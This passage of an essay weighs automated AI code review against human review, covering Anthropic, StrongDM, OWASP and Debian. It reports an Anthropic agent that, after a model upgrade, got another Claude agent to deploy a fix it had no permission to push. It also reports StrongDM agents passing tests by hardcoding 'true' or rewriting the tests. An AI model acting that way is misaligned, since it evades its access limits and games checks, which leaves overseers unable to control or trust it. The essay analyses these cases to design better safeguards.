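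Clinton also cites Intercom, a software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Intercom doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%, or about two-thirds per deployment. This is encouraging, but Intercom may have improved its tests or rollouts at the same time.

### What the security team does instead of reading every change

Anthropic's security team now spends less time on individual changes and more on the system that reviews them. Claude assesses the security risk of each new project from its design document, and a project team can approve its own launch if Claude rates the risk low enough. When an AI reviewer is new, people must approve its comments. The team also tests these reviewers by trying to get malicious changes past them, but Clinton doesn't report the results.

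Automated tests check rules that must always hold, such as "user A can never read user B's data", and trigger extra human review, because a short change in low-risk code can still expose something important. Conventional security scanners also run on the pull requests, and a log records each automated approval and its reasons.

One incident shows why Anthropic still wants some human gates. Its agent for investigating failures can read logs, write documents and post messages, but cannot deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught this. Clinton concluded that limits should apply to what an agent can access and do, including its access to other agents, and should not rely on its instructions.

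### StrongDM's rule against human review

StrongDM's AI team began work in July 2025 with a charter whose most important line was "Hands off". In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's chief technology officer, gives the team the rule that people must not write or review code. Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, compared the team to a "dark factory", a term for software production in which nobody looks at the code.

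People still decide what the software should do, and StrongDM also leaves "systems-level correction" to them. People provide the specifications, and the agents write, test and revise the code until the results are good enough.

Ordinary tests were not enough for this, because an agent would sometimes pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", and it could also rewrite a test stored beside the code. The team therefore uses what it calls scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase so that the agent can't see them in advance.

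An AI model judges the results. The team's measure, satisfaction, is the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user:

**satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs**

Suppose the software runs each of 40 scenarios 25 times, and 975 of the 1,000 runs would satisfy the user. The score is 97.5%, but the other 25 runs could all belong to one scenario, in which a dismissed employee should lose access to the company's servers and doesn't. Because a high average can include a scenario that fails every time, a security product needs a separate pass mark for scenarios like this one.

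The team also built working replicas of six outside services, including Slack and the sign-in service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these replicas and try failures that would be dangerous on the real services. Agents presumably wrote the replicas too, since people on the team don't write code. If the agents misunderstood how Okta removes a user, the product and the replica could contain the same mistake, and the tests would still pass.

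This approach could catch some faults that human reviewers miss. For the finance department's firewall rule, a scenario that checks that a warehouse scanner can't reach the database would expose the /16. But someone has to think of that scenario. If every scenario tests something that ought to work, an over-wide permission will pass them all. McCarthy explains the method but gives no satisfaction scores or count of faults that reached customers, so his account doesn't show how well it works.

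### OWASP's rule and Debian's vote

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, takes the opposite position. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells developers not to deploy AI-generated code "that no human has reviewed and approved", and not to treat an AI system's approval as a substitute. It also says that every change needs a human owner and that whoever approves it should understand it.

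OWASP also advises writing the tests for security-critical functions by hand, because tests written by the agent that wrote the code give no independent assurance. Reviewers should read every file, since agents often edit files unrelated to the request.

Much of this advice rests on professional judgement. OWASP added a warning about trusting AI-generated code to its list of the top security risks. Tanya Janca, the list's lead author, said they had no data showing that such code caused significantly more risk than human-written code, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*.

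Debian, a free operating system maintained largely by volunteers, put its policy on AI-assisted contributions to a vote in August 2026. Under its *General Resolution* (2026), contributors are "expected to understand, review, test" and, where appropriate, modify AI output before they submit it, and they remain responsible for it. This is weaker than a requirement for human review of all pull requests, which Newman and colleagues attribute to both Debian and OWASP. The resolution adds no second reviewer, so the contributor may be the only person who reads the draft, and separation of duties would treat that as an author's self-check.

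The winning text, which only encourages disclosure, beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. It also beat, by 203 to 148, an alternative under which contributors should disclose substantial AI use. A complete ban needed a three-to-one majority but lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* objects that Debian relies entirely on human review to address AI risk, and that such review is among the first things to lapse when the volume of code rises.

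### Is human review the slowest step?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that making people review everything agents write is a dead end, because human review can't keep up and gives no meaningful assurance anyway. Clinton makes the point about speed with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If review takes a share r of the original time and the rest becomes s times as fast, then

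**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (r + (1 − r)/s)**

Suppose human review used to take 20% of the total time, and AI makes the other 80% of the work eight times as fast. The whole process becomes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1), or about 3.3 times as fast. Even if that other work took no time, the process would be only five times as fast as before. Halving the review time while keeping the eightfold gain would also make it five times as fast, and removing human review would make it ten times as fast.

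Companies will want gains this large. But the formula counts review only as delay and leaves out the faults it prevents. It also leaves out new work, such as writing scenarios, reading samples and repairing what gets through. AI review also costs money. At $20 each, 1,000 reviews cost $20,000, which is still cheap compared with engineers' time, since $20 pays for only 12 minutes of work at $100 an hour.

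Monperrus is partly right about assurance, since programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39% of hidden faults. But fixing that many is still worthwhile when a fault could let a stranger read customers' files. The result supports giving people fewer changes to review, with more time for each, more than it supports ending human review.

### Who answers for a change that nobody read?

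Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's approach "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior", and that existing regulation is not ready for it. OWASP's answer is that the person who approves a change is accountable for it, so every change must have a human approver.

Anthropic replies that people can remain accountable without reading everything. Organisations already work this way when they approve a routine change in advance and let staff repeat it. A named engineer could likewise answer for the decision to let Claude merge changes to a certain part of the website, for the tests that cover it, and for stopping the arrangement if it goes wrong.

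This is a reasonable form of accountability if that engineer has the authority to stop it and enough information to know when. Logs and samples provide some of that information, but they do little to protect against a fault in any one change. If people read one automated approval in 20 at random, 19 out of 20 faulty changes will go unread on average. Weighting the sample by risk helps only with faults in places that already look risky. Customers who lose data will care more about whether anyone could have stopped the change than about who owned the policy.

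Who bears the harm also matters. A company that merges a faulty colour scheme for its own dashboard can fix it the next day. StrongDM's customers rely on its software for security and can't easily inspect how the company tested it, so they have a stronger claim to having a named person examine the parts that control access.

### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistake

InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quotes a critic who asked, "Claude is writing the code and Claude is reviewing it?" If the model has misunderstood something, a second copy may misunderstand it too. Clinton replies that Anthropic's review agents "do not share biases and blindspots" because each has its own narrow task. This is a surprisingly strong claim about agents that may all run on the same model, and he offers no data for it.

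Suppose a hypothetical batch of changes contains 100 faults. Any one agent has a 90% chance of catching each of the first 60. The other 40 depend on a local rule that nobody has written down, so no agent can recognise them. On average, one agent would miss six of the first group and all 40 of the second, or 46 in total. Three agents, even if their misses in the first group were independent, would together miss almost none of that group (60 × 0.1³ = 0.06) but still all 40 of the second.

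Separate agents help with the first kind of fault, because an agent that starts afresh isn't committed to the author's reasoning and can notice a slip the author missed. StrongDM's hidden scenarios also help, by preventing the author from fitting the code to the test. To catch the second kind, the reviewer needs information the author lacked. It could come from a record of past incidents, a conventional scanner, a model from another company, or an engineer who remembers why the rule exists.

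People also share blind spots. None of the readers at Deloitte or its client caught the invented books before publication. Anthropic's retrospective test is evidence that its agents catch some faults people miss, while people catch breaches of unwritten rules that agents may miss. Both are reasons to use agents and people together wherever a fault would do serious harm.

### Who will still understand the code?

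One argument in the proposal for a complete ban at Debian was that newcomers who rely on AI don't learn how the system works, so they can't replace the experienced people who leave. This argument applies well beyond open source. Newman and colleagues found some support for it among developers, 50% of whom agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new approaches to coding, while 28% disagreed.

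According to InfoQ, Anthropic says that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of its code. That alone is not very worrying, since few people ever understood all of a large program, and an agent can explain an unfamiliar part on request. Monperrus goes further and argues that agents can serve every stated goal of code review, which would include spreading knowledge.

But an explanation on request helps only someone who knows what to ask and can tell when the answer is wrong. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee on days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic still relies on people to approve critical code, choose the risk tiers and judge the sampled approvals. These jobs require knowing the system, which engineers used to learn partly by reading ordinary changes.

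Anthropic could use its samples partly for this purpose. A junior engineer could read a few automatically approved changes each week, write down what each one does and might break, then discuss them with whoever owns that part of the code. This would take perhaps two hours a week and would not delay the changes, because Claude would already have merged them.
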